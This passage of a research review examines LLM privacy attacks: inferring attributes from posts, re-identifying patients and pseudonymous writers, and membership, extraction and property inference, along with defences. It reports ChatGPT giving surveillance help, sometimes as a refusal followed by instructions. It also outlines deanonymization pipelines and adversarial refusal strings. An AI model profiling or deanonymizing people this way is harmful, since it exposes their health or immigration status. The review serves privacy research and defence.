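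One likely reason for the lack of tests is that researchers would have to know participants' true legal status, and a list of people with expired visas could do great harm if it leaked or a court ordered its release. The field is also small. Only 5.8% of the privacy papers that Mireshghallah and Li sorted dealt with indirect attribute inference, and many of those examined older techniques, such as recovering attributes from the numerical representations that models make of text.

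### People who keep the fact to themselves

Most of these experiments used people who had revealed something about themselves. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) criticises earlier tests for relying on clean data designed to contain sensitive information, when most of what people post is noisy and may have nothing to do with their personal attributes. Du and colleagues tried to address this by replacing a tenth of each invented user's comments with comments from other users. AutoProfiler's accuracy dropped only slightly, but real accounts are a much harder test because they may contain hundreds of irrelevant posts for every revealing one.

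Staab and colleagues also ran a simulation closer to the case of someone hiding a fact. They gave a chatbot the secret task of finding out users' location, age and sex through friendly conversation. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, whom the researchers had instructed not to reveal any of the three. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot was right 59% of the time.

| Attribute | GPT-4 reading Reddit comments | GPT-4 questioning simulated users who were told not to reveal it |
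|---|---|---|
| Location | 86% | 60% |
| Age | 78% | 50% |
| Sex | 98% | 68% |

The two columns come from different people and different texts, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much caution helps. For sex, 68% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The chatbot's success with location is more worrying, because location has far more possible answers.

Wang and colleagues likewise told their characters to treat personal information as private by default, and the characters still revealed a lot. A language model playing a cautious person may be less careful than someone who fears deportation. But Tomás would have to stay careful for years, because a system like AutoProfiler can read everything he has posted under the same nickname.

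### Rewriting, blocking and refusal

The best-tested way to protect a text uses two models. One tries to infer the writer's attributes, the other rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the process repeats. In Tomás's comment, "tule fog" might become "fog" and "my pens" might become "my prescription". Staab and others proposed this method in 2025, and Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*.

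GPT-4o correctly inferred 71% of attributes from unprotected, invented comments. Adversarial rewriting reduced this to 39% with GPT-3.5 as the rewriter and 26% with GPT-4o. Yan and colleagues' version, TRACE, also gives the rewriting model the words that contribute most to the inference and a description of how an attacker might reason from them. TRACE reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 28% with GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, clearly better than the older method, and to 27% with GPT-4o, slightly worse. On a second set of invented profiles, TRACE did better than the older method with either rewriter.

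Rewriting also changes what people wrote. Another language model scored the rewritten texts on readability and on how well they kept the original meaning. With GPT-3.5, TRACE scored 81 out of 100 and the older method 92. With GPT-4o, TRACE scored 87 and the older method 88. Small losses of meaning may matter little in a post about fog, but a patient asking about a drug needs to name it.

The second half of Yan and colleagues' defence, called RPS, leaves the original text alone and adds a short string of characters that makes the attacking model refuse to answer. They tested both methods on each attribute, with a version of Meta's Llama 2 as the attacker:

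| Attribute | No defence | TRACE (rewriting) | RPS (added string) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| Location | 74% | 7% | 0% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% | 0% |
| Sex | 79% | 53% | 0% |
| Income | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Rewriting works very well for location and place of birth, where removing a few clues leaves the attacker with thousands of possible answers. The attacker's 53% accuracy for sex is close to what guessing would achieve. Rewriting protects income poorly, reducing accuracy by only ten percentage points. Yan and colleagues did not test health or legal status. Legal status has few possible values, so even a perfect rewrite would leave an attacker with a fair chance of guessing it.

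The near-zero figures for RPS call for more caution. The defender needs access to the attacking model's internal probabilities to find a string that works, so Yan and colleagues could not apply the method to GPT-4o or Google's Gemini, although strings made for one model protected against some others. An attacker who meets a refusal can still guess at random, and the researchers calculate that such guesses would be right about 13% to 18% of the time. The attacker could also delete the odd-looking string, and a human reader would ignore it.

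Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model tended to name an attribute even after refusing. For such models, Yan and colleagues designed a string that pushes them towards a wrong answer, and it lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 58% to 10%. A wrong answer about someone's age may be harmless, but one about legal status could mark a citizen as an undocumented immigrant.

Models that refused to profile people would protect them without any effort on their part, but companies have not made their models refuse reliably. In Staab's 2023 experiment, Meta's models refused none of the requests to profile Reddit users, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments about subjects such as domestic violence, so a filter for upsetting content may have caused them.

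In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) studied surveillance more generally. Between March and May 2026, they sent ChatGPT 55 plainly worded requests on tasks ranging from camera networks to profiling individuals. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them, and some of its answers across the study contained a refusal followed by instructions. Hussain and Vincent designed the requests to explore what ChatGPT would produce, so the proportion does not show how often it would help a typical user.

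Stricter refusals would cover only models that a company controls. Du and colleagues also ran AutoProfiler with Llama 3, which anyone can download and run themselves. With Llama 3, AutoProfiler correctly inferred 82% to 84% of the Twitter users' attributes, compared with 86% to 90% with GPT-4.

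## Experiments on re-identifying patients and pseudonymous writers

Re-identification goes beyond guessing a writer's age, city or illness and names the person. Researchers have tried it on hospital records with the identifiers removed and on posts written under nicknames, and so far the posts have proved much easier. Even with generous help, an attack on redacted hospital notes picked the right patient only about once in 300 tries. A language model with web access identified two thirds of a group of test users on a discussion site, for a few dollars each.

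### Hospital records and public lists

In the best-known case, Latanya Sweeney matched Massachusetts insurance records to a voter list. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, reports that the records covered about 135,000 state employees and their relatives, and that the insurance agency had sold a copy to industry. She bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. Six voters on it had Governor William Weld's birth date, three of those six were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code.

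Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, disputes that the voter list proved the medical record was Weld's. The list contained 54,805 people in a city of about 99,000, so a man missing from it could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. Barth-Jones puts the chance of that at about 35%. Weld had also collapsed at a graduation ceremony in front of television cameras, and newspapers had reported his hospital and diagnosis, which was enough to confirm the record without the voter list.

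Barth-Jones is right that a match is less certain when the list is incomplete. But patients other than governors also appear in the news. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, Sweeney (2013) used hospital records that the state sold for $50, without names or addresses. She collected 81 cases from local news stories containing the word "hospitalized", and 35 of them matched exactly one record. A reporter checked the matches by contacting the patients. Sweeney points out that employers and lenders often know the same kind of facts about a person's hospital stay.

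The Massachusetts data predated HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, which would have removed the exact birth dates and shortened the ZIP codes. Tables that follow the rule have been much harder to re-identify. Barth-Jones describes a 2011 test by a federal health technology office, in which experts tried to match about 15,000 Safe Harbor records to an expensive commercial database. The hospital system confirmed two matches, or 0.013%. In 2007, Sweeney gave a federal committee an estimate of 0.04% for such data.

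Neither figure covers doctors' notes. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) cites a review that found only six publicised attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text.

### Redacted notes from a New York hospital

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, attacked notes directly. They worked with 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York, in four steps:

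1. A program called Philter removed the identifiers from the notes.
2. The researchers trained a small language model on the redacted notes of 80% of the patients, together with the right answers, to predict six facts. These were the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether their area's income was above or below the median, and the year and month of the note.
3. The model predicted the same six facts for about 17,000 patients whose notes it had not seen.
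4. The attack looked up everyone in a patient database who fitted the predictions and picked one of them at random.

The chance of success is the probability that the group contains the right patient, divided by the number of people in it. For example, if the group contains the right patient 17% of the time and has 50 members, the chance of naming the patient is 0.17 / 50, or 0.34%. A looser search includes the right patient more often but returns a bigger group, so Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of strict and loose predictions. The best combination also reached 0.34%. Guessing the most common value of each fact reached at most 0.0091%, so the model did about 37 times better.

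The model recovered sex with more than 99.7% accuracy. This is less alarming than it sounds, because Safe Harbor allows notes to include the patient's sex, which a single "she" reveals. Notes may also include the year.

The borough is more interesting, since Safe Harbor removes places smaller than a state. Jiang and colleagues measured these predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For Brooklyn, AUC is roughly the chance that the model gives a higher Brooklyn score to a random patient from Brooklyn than to a random patient from elsewhere. They averaged the AUC over the boroughs. Random guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100.

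| What the model read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 50.00 |
| The diagnosis alone | 58.57 |
| The de-identified note | 78.35 |
| The original note | 82.78 |

Jiang and colleagues explain these results with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A patient's identity affects sensitive details such as their ZIP code, medical facts such as a pregnancy, and harmless-looking facts such as a hobby. All three affect what the doctor writes. Redaction cuts the arrow from the sensitive details to the note, but it leaves two "backdoor paths", one through the medical facts and one through the harmless-looking ones. A reader can use either to infer what kind of person the patient is, and from that a likely ZIP code. In their example, a redacted note describes a pregnant patient who loves dressage, so she is an adult woman and probably lives in a wealthy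 area. In Tomás's letter, the insulin would be on the medical path, and a remark about night shifts at a packing plant would be on the other.

They call the result a paradox, because the medical content that makes a note worth sharing also leaks identity. From the small gap between 78.35 and 82.78, they argue that the vast majority of re-identification risk comes from content that the rules treat as safe. The paths are real, but the table doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it measures how well a model guesses a borough. Leaving a patient's name in the note would hardly change that score, since a name reveals little about where someone lives, but it would identify the patient at once. Part of the 78.35 may also come from identifiers that Philter missed, such as the abbreviation for a local clinic.

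### A complete list and a national estimate

The 0.34% depends on two advantages given to the attacker. The attacker had a complete list of the patients, so the problem that Barth-Jones found with the Cambridge voter list could not arise. The attacker also had well over 100,000 redacted notes from the same hospital, matched to the right answers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, but reply that a real attacker could use voter lists, stolen data and far stronger models. Their own model had only 110 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, and the attack's last step was a random pick, which is a crude method. But a voter list would not be enough for this attack, because it does not record when someone's doctor wrote a note or what insurance they had. Someone who has a list with those details probably works for the hospital or has stolen its files, and may already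 know the diagnoses.

The method also gave the attacker no way to tell which names were correct. At a success rate of 0.34%, about 293 of every 294 names would be wrong. An insurer could do little with such a list unless it had another way to check each name.

Jiang and colleagues then apply the 0.34% rate to the 278 million people who live in US cities and warn that more than 800,000 could be exposed. (The multiplication gives about 945,000.) This is the weakest part of the paper, because the rate depends on how many people share the same six facts. Those facts have 5,760 possible combinations. If people were spread evenly across them, each combination would match about three of the 17,000 patients but about 48,000 of the 278 million city residents, so the same six predictions would be almost useless for picking out one resident.

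An earlier attack did much better with richer information. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, trained a model to match redacted notes on heart failure patients to profiles containing up to 14 details, including birth date, address and record number. After the best of three redaction tools had masked more than 20% of the text, the model still matched about 9% of patients correctly in a database of several thousand. It identified one patient from age, sex and city of origin, because nobody else in the database shared all three.

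The 9% comes from notes that Morris and colleagues selected for being easy to match. When they used the first note for each patient, the model identified only 5% of the patients. Its accuracy on the training notes rose to 90% when they chose the notes with the most identifying details and let the model read four times as much of each. After they redacted notes of this kind, the model still identified 9%. This result is a reason for caution about reports with a full patient header, but it is a poor estimate of the risk for ordinary progress notes.

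### The case for sharing records

Researchers use de-identified records to study which treatments work, and patients would be worse off if that stopped. Barth-Jones adds that changing records until several patients look alike distorts the statistical relationships in the data, often without the researcher noticing, and can lead to bad medical decisions. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) write in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* that if lawmakers decide de-identification does not work, hospitals may share less data, but they may also share more of it with the identifiers left in.

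The two sides disagree less about what to do than their papers' titles suggest. Jiang and colleagues want stricter vetting of researchers for riskier data, regular audits, and an end to telling patients that de-identified means anonymous, but they do not ask hospitals to stop sharing notes. The 2025 review of clinical free text recommends secure data environments, where approved researchers analyse the notes on a controlled system and cannot bring in a second data set to match them against. According to the review, nobody has published a way to re-identify patients under those conditions. Secure environments seem a better safeguard for notes than redaction alone, because they block the linking step that every attack above needed. They do not protect patients whose notes a hospital has already sold, since a buyer can copy them.

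### Better redaction tools and incomplete answer keys

Redaction tools have improved. Researchers test a tool by having people mark every identifier in a set of notes, then measuring the tool's precision and recall against those marks.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models with two purpose-built tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a recall of 96% and a precision of 88%. TiDE, a Stanford tool, had a recall of 76%, though the researchers ran it without the list of each patient's real details that it normally uses. The models' lead was much smaller on a second set of notes from the same hospital, which contained mostly standard identifiers such as names and dates.

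The models also removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked, and these were first counted as mistakes. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all 49 were real identifiers, including abbreviations such as TCH for Texas Children's Hospital, building names and codes for operating rooms. The annotators had seen these every day and overlooked them. Palacios and colleagues then corrected the answer key for the ten notes with the most disagreements. Against the corrected key, the same model's recall on those notes with its basic instructions fell from 97% to 85%. The drop would probably be smaller on typical notes, but it means that a tool may score near 100% because the answer key misses the same identifiers. When the researchers told the model which kinds of local names to look for, it found 48 of the 61 identifiers it had been missing.

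Sending notes to an outside company for redaction creates another disclosure, which many hospitals forbid. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, therefore combined fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and a general language model that runs on a single graphics card. On a set of nursing notes, this combination missed 10 of 889 identifiers, compared with 35 for the best earlier model he tested. But its precision was about 54%, so nearly half of what it removed was ordinary text. A second setting, without the clinical model, had a precision of 83% and a recall of 96.5%. Asking the language model to check its own output worsened the results, because it put back a quarter of the real identifiers.

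Removing too much text from patient records can delete medically important information. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) found that most evaluations count deleting a diagnosis and deleting the word "the" as equal errors. They also tested ClinicalBERT, a widely used model. Its precision was 89% on discharge summaries from a public data set that its developers had used in training, but only 20% on referral letters to rheumatologists, so a hospital can't assume that a published score will hold for its own notes.

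None of these scores measures the chance that someone could still identify a patient. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this about their own comparison of tools in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, and note that the remaining risk also depends on what the text still contains. A perfect tool would remove Tomás's name and clinic from his letter but leave in the packing plant. An attack like the one by Morris and colleagues can measure this risk, and a hospital already has the patient list and training notes it requires. The hospital could run the attack before release and withhold any notes that the model still matches to patients.

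### From a nickname to a name

Posts written under a nickname don't go through redaction, and their writers may keep posting for years. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify these writers.

The first test used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked a model with web search to find the person. It identified 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% at a precision of 90%, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each profile cost $1 to $4. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%.

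Lermen and colleagues also ran the model on interviews that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. From 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research, the model proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine correct. They could not be sure, because they had only the transcripts and the scientists' public profiles. Still, the scientists had not linked the interviews to their identities themselves, and the redactions were meant to protect them. Scientists are unusually exposed in one respect, because a description of a project can lead directly to a published paper.

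Web search hides which part of the work the model does. For larger tests, the researchers built a system with four stages:

- *Extract*: a model summarises each person's posts into a list of revealing details.
- *Search*: software turns the summaries into numerical form and finds the profiles closest in meaning.
- *Reason*: a stronger model compares the closest candidates and chooses one or none.
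- *Calibrate*: the system rates its confidence in each match and discards the doubtful ones.

The attack on the New York notes lacked this last stage, which lets an attacker name fewer people but get nearly all of those names right.

In the main test, Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the one belonging to each person. For comparison, they adapted a well-known older method that had been used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviewers. They also split individual Reddit users' histories in two, by community or by date, and tried to match the halves.

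| Task | Recall of older method at 99% precision | Recall with language models at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Two halves of a Reddit user's film comments | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap | Close to 0% | About a third |

Most of the gain in the LinkedIn test came from the reasoning stage, as search alone reached 4.4%. Some of the Hacker News posts may have been in the models' training data, but memorization alone would not explain why recall rose from 36% to 45% when the researchers let the same model reason for longer.

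### Why the test accounts were easier

To score an attack, researchers have to know who is behind each account. The Hacker News users had revealed this themselves, so they had little reason to hide their employer, city or projects, and those details remained after their names were removed. Someone who opens an account to ask about HIV medication is likely to be more careful. The split Reddit histories avoid this problem, but two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's public and secret accounts do. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for these reasons.

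They argue that precision should carry over better, since a well-calibrated attack has no reason to make more wrong guesses about an average user. That holds only if the person is there to be found. In the LinkedIn test, everyone had an account in the pool. In practice, most people an attacker looks for will have none, and each of them is a chance for a false match. Lermen and colleagues give the formula themselves:

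precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of people who have an account in the pool. TPR is the share of those people whom the attack matches to the correct account, and FMR is the share whom it matches to the wrong one. FPIR is the share of people without an account in the pool whom the attack still matches to one. In an invented example, TPR is 45%, and FMR and FPIR are each 0.5%. If everyone has an account in the pool, precision is 99%. If only one person in 100 does, precision falls to 47%, so most of the matches are wrong.

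An attacker can reduce false matches by keeping only the most confident ones. For the Reddit test with the one-year gap, Lermen and colleagues calculate that a version of their attack would still find about 9% of the users who have a match, with 90% of its matches correct, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. To achieve this, the attack could wrongly match only about one in a million people who have no match. The researchers tested 5,000 such people, far too few to measure a rate that low.

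### Posting about an illness or a visa

Lermen and colleagues did not test people who post about an illness or their immigration status under a nickname, and such a test would be hard to run ethically. The closest evidence on criminal records is mildly reassuring, since they cite work by Nyffenegger and others in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

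Tomás would be harder to identify with a web search than a typical Hacker News user, because he has no LinkedIn page and has published nothing that could be matched to his posts. The danger is greater if the attacker already has a short list. His employer knows who works nights at the plant and roughly how old they are. A manager who suspected that one of 200 workers had written the post about fog and insulin pens would have a far easier task than finding one account among 89,000. In the LinkedIn test, cutting the pool from 89,000 to 1,000 raised recall from 55% to 68% at 90% precision.

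Tomás's posts on other subjects matter as much as his posts about diabetes. In the film test, the attack found 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both halves of their history, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Tomás has used the same nickname for years to post about football, work, his sister's wedding and his insulin, which gives an attacker many points of comparison. A new account used for one question and then abandoned would give very few. Many people can't easily use accounts this way, because patient forums are most useful to members who return and get to know each other.

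Companies could limit bulk downloads of posts or train their models to refuse. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals would stop an attack like theirs, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Better protection for the real writers also would not help people whom an attack names by mistake. In the first test, one name in ten was wrong. If the post were about an expired visa, such an error could send an immigration officer to the home of someone who did not write it.

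## Experiments on extracting sensitive facts from trained models

Someone looking for Tomás's diagnosis could also try a model trained on his records. Suppose he attends a diabetes clinic that trains a language model on its patients' letters to help doctors draft new ones. The clinic keeps the letters private but lets outsiders use the model. Researchers have tried four kinds of attack on models like this.

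| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A record, and the model's confidence when it reads that record | Whether the record was in the training data, which could show that someone is the clinic's patient |
| Model inversion or attribute inference | The model and most of a person's record | The missing detail, such as a gene or a diagnosis |
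| Extraction | The ability to send prompts, often with the opening of a training text | Text that the model has memorised |
| Property inference | The ability to send many prompts | A fact about the whole data set, such as the share of patients with HIV |

Extraction attacks have produced the clearest leaks, from models that developers had fine-tuned (trained further) on patient records. Membership inference has been weak so far, and many apparent successes at attribute inference turn out to be good guesses.

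### A drug dose and a gene

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. Part of the difference in dose comes from two genes, so researchers have built formulas that predict a patient's dose from those genes and from age, height, weight and other details. They often publish the formula and keep the patients' data private.

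Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, asked whether someone could use a formula that calculates warfarin doses from patients' genes and other traits to infer a patient's genes from the dose. They built the formula from the data of 2,644 patients. In their attack, which they called model inversion, the attacker knew a patient's dose, some basic facts such as age and race, and how common each gene variant was. The attacker tried every variant in the formula and chose the one that best explained the dose, giving more weight to common variants.

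The attack correctly identified a patient's variant of one gene up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% without the formula. It was about four percentage points more accurate for patients whose data had gone into the formula than for other patients.

Fredrikson and colleagues then rebuilt the formula with differential privacy. With ε at 1 or below, the attack no longer worked. But in simulated clinical trials, formulas with ε up to 5 raised the risk of death by as much as 26% compared with the usual practice of starting everyone on the same dose. A hospital would do better to keep to the usual practice than to use these formulas, and it would not expose anyone's genetic data.

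### Telling a leak from a good guess

The warfarin attack succeeded mostly because the gene affects the dose, so anyone who knows a patient's dose can better guess the gene, whether or not the patient was in the study. A model trained directly to predict the gene did about five points better than the attack, so a researcher with similar data would not have needed the dosing formula. The attack did four points better on the study's patients than on other patients, and only that difference is evidence that the formula leaked information about individuals.

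Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested this objection by comparing several published attacks with imputation, the ordinary statistical practice of filling in a missing value from the rest of a record. The attacks targeted models trained on census and Texas hospital records. Three of them did worse in three out of four tests than always guessing the most common value.

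They then set a more realistic task. From 10,000 hospital patients in the training data, the attacker had to name the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of all the patients were, so random picks would be right 28% of the time. The attacker also had some complete records of other patients to learn from. This table shows the share of the 100 names that were correct:

| Other patients' records the attacker had | Imputation, without the model | Imputation plus the model's answers | Imputation plus the model's internal workings |
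|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with plenty of data gained almost nothing from the model. An attacker with just 50 records gained a lot, but only by examining the artificial neurons inside the model that responded most strongly to Hispanic patients' records.

The attack worked equally well on patients who had never been in the training data, so even this was not a leak about individuals. Jayaraman and Evans also found about 39 Hispanic patients per run whom the attack identified but imputation missed. When they deleted those patients' records and retrained the model, about 23 of the 39 were still exposed. The model had learned how ethnicity correlates with other details in Texas hospitals, and an attacker who lacked that knowledge could get it from the model.

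Some experts would call that kind of inference science, as they did in the dispute over the US census. Jayaraman and Evans agree when the statistics are already public. When they are not, releasing the model gives an attacker new information, and a patient cannot prevent this by withholding their own record. The choice of defence depends heavily on which kind of inference it was, though this makes no difference to the person harmed.

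In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts a patient's next diagnoses, drugs and lab tests would reveal sensitive conditions. They removed any codes that directly revealed a sensitive condition from part of a real patient's record, gave the model the rest, and checked whether it added the condition back. When given only a patient's age, the model never added the condition often enough to count. When given the first 50 codes, it flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition and was right about 72% of them, but it found only 11% of the patients who had one.

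Some of these were plainly good guesses. For one patient, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more worried by the case of a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. They saw no relevant clue in the record, but heavy drinkers fall more often, so this could be a reasonable guess too.

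To settle such cases, they change a personal detail such as the patient's age and run the model again. If the prediction disappears after a small change, they treat it as memorised. In the two cases they describe in detail, the prediction stayed the same for patients of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. The test takes little compute, but age also affects which illnesses people get, so a changed prediction doesn't prove that the model memorised a patient's data. Retraining the model without the patient's data, as Jayaraman and Evans did, is a much better test but takes far more compute.

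### Was this patient in the training data?

Membership inference relies on models assigning slightly higher probability to text they were trained on. The strongest versions involve training many "reference" models, some with a given text and some without it, to measure how much difference it makes. This takes a lot of computation for language models, so most researchers had used weaker methods.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on ordinary web text, the largest with about a billion parameters. They measured the attacks' success by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. With typical training, the attacks scored below 0.7 on every model tested and 0.553 on the largest.

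Some earlier studies had reported about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues explain that those studies often used old web pages as the training texts and newer pages as the texts outside the training set, so an attack could succeed just by telling old pages from new ones.

Models trained on small groups of patients often memorise a lot, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026). But in the most direct test on a clinical language model, membership inference, which tries to identify the data a model was trained on, barely worked. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested a model fine-tuned on de-identified hospital records, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others. The AUC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. When the attack was set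 to wrongly flag only 1% of the outside pairs, it found 1.46% of the training pairs.

If one candidate in 100 had been in the training data, fewer than 2% of the flagged candidates would actually have been in it, so an attacker could do very little with the results. Tonekaboni and colleagues also tried membership inference on their model and found no statistically significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data.

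These attacks are also limited because they start from a record. Someone who holds Tomás's clinic letter already knows that he has diabetes. They would learn something new from membership only if the attack worked from harmless details. Nemecek and colleagues moved slightly closer to such a test by rewording the questions and answers. The attack did equally well, but the reworded versions kept all the medical facts.

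### Text that models repeat

Extraction needs no guesswork about confidence scores, because the model writes out the sensitive text itself. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to suggest diagnoses. They deliberately left the identifiers in. Then they gave each model the opening of a record and checked whether its continuation matched the original for at least 30 tokens in a row. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

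| Length of the opening | General Llama 3 before fine-tuning | The same model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0% | 2.3% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

The middle column matters because hospital records contain a lot of standard wording, which a model can reproduce without having been trained on that record. At 500 tokens, this wording accounts for about a quarter of the matches. Most of the rest probably came from the training data.

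The fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers across 10,000 outputs: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to doctors, since the example Li and colleagues give is a doctor's signature on a report.

They also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records. The detection software had missed 30 identifiers in these outputs, though 23 were only the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor allows. More importantly, the outputs contained 98 other sensitive details, most of which de-identification would have left in place. Nineteen concerned drug, alcohol or other abuse, and others described lab results, medicines and family members. Immigration status was not among the categories, but a doctor's remark about an expired visa is the same kind of text.

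Stopping the training earlier would have helped only a little. The second model, already trained on medical text, memorised substantially more by the third or fourth pass through the records, but its diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. A hospital that wants the most accurate model will therefore get one that has memorised some of its patients' records.

Large general models can repeat personal details too. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tried to extract email addresses and phone numbers from models that had trained on a public collection of company emails. They recovered more from larger models, and details that appeared more often in the training data were easier to extract.

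Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on a text and how easily they could extract it. A developer who runs only a membership test may therefore get a reassuring score for a model that can still output patient records.

### Facts about a whole clinic

Property inference reveals facts about a group. For example, it could show that an unusually large share of a clinic's patients have HIV without revealing which ones. A group fact about legal status could be enough to cause harm. If a model revealed that many of a clinic's letters mention immigration problems, immigration officers might investigate the clinic. Nobody has published a test of that case.

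In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors, then tried to infer the share of female patients and how often the conversations concerned mental illness, digestive illness or childbirth.

In the simpler attack, the attacker asks the model to write many new patient messages and counts how many have the property. This was very effective on models trained to continue both sides of the conversation. It worked less well for patients' sex when the model was trained to write only the doctor's replies, because patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages. A second attack worked better in that case. The attacker trains several similar models on data with known proportions of women, records how often each one uses certain words, and compares the target model with them.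 To do this, the attacker needs similar conversations and must know how the developer trained the target.

Differential privacy gives little protection here because it hides the effect of a single record, while the property is shared across thousands of records. In a follow-up paper, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tried alignment training, in which developers reward a model for the outputs they prefer. Suppose 70% of the patients in the training data are women and the hospital wants to hide this. It could reward the model for writing about men until about half of the patients it invents are male. An attacker who counts them would then estimate that 50% of the patients in the training data are women.

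Both versions of this defence blocked the existing attacks and kept the models useful. Huang and colleagues designed the rewards specifically to hide such facts, so the result may not extend to the ordinary safety training of a commercial chatbot. The hospital also has to decide in advance which facts to hide. Protection against the word-counting attack is less certain, because the training does not target that attack directly and the protection depends on the model still using much the same words for each group.

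### What machines pass to each other

Companies sometimes split a language model across several machines. The user's phone might run the first few layers and send the resulting numbers, called intermediate states, to a server that runs the rest. Many people have assumed that this protects the user because the server never receives the text.

*Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that infers sensitive attributes from a model's intermediate states. The attack compares these states with those for a list of possible attributes and picks the closest match. In the best results on three real-world data sets, the first choice was correct 98% to 99.7% of the time. The attacker has to choose from a prepared list, which is easier than answering an open question, but a list of common diagnoses or visa types would not be hard to write.

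This attack exposes what a user is typing now, regardless of what the model learned in training. If Tomás asked such a system about his insulin, the company running the server could probably learn about his diabetes without receiving the text of his question.

### Who could run these attacks

Only the simpler property attack works for a stranger who can do no more than send prompts to an ordinary chatbot and read its answers. Nemecek's attack also needs the probability the model gives to each token. Li's prompts contained the opening of a real patient's record, and the successful attack by Jayaraman and Evans needed both access to the model's internal workings and most of the patient's details. The strong attack by Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each test.

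Hospital staff, suppliers and anyone who can download the model are therefore best placed to run the other attacks. Staff with access to the original records have no need to attack the model. The risk is greater when a hospital shares a fine-tuned model with a company or publishes it for other researchers, because the recipients can then examine it for as long as they like.

A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe, because a better attack may succeed. The paper on clinical security auditors notes that a standard form of membership inference substantially underestimates the true leakage. This is a problem for the European rule that lets a developer use simulated attacks as evidence that a model is anonymous, because a developer who chooses a weak attack will get a favorable result.

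### What the defences achieve and cost

The easiest defence is deduplication, which means removing repeated text before training. Hayes and colleagues showed why repetition matters by comparing a small model trained once on a full data set with one trained twice on half of it. The AUC of their attack was 0.62 on the first and 0.74 on the second. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend minimising repeated personal information. But software that removes identical passages will miss a diagnosis that Tomás's doctor words differently in each letter.

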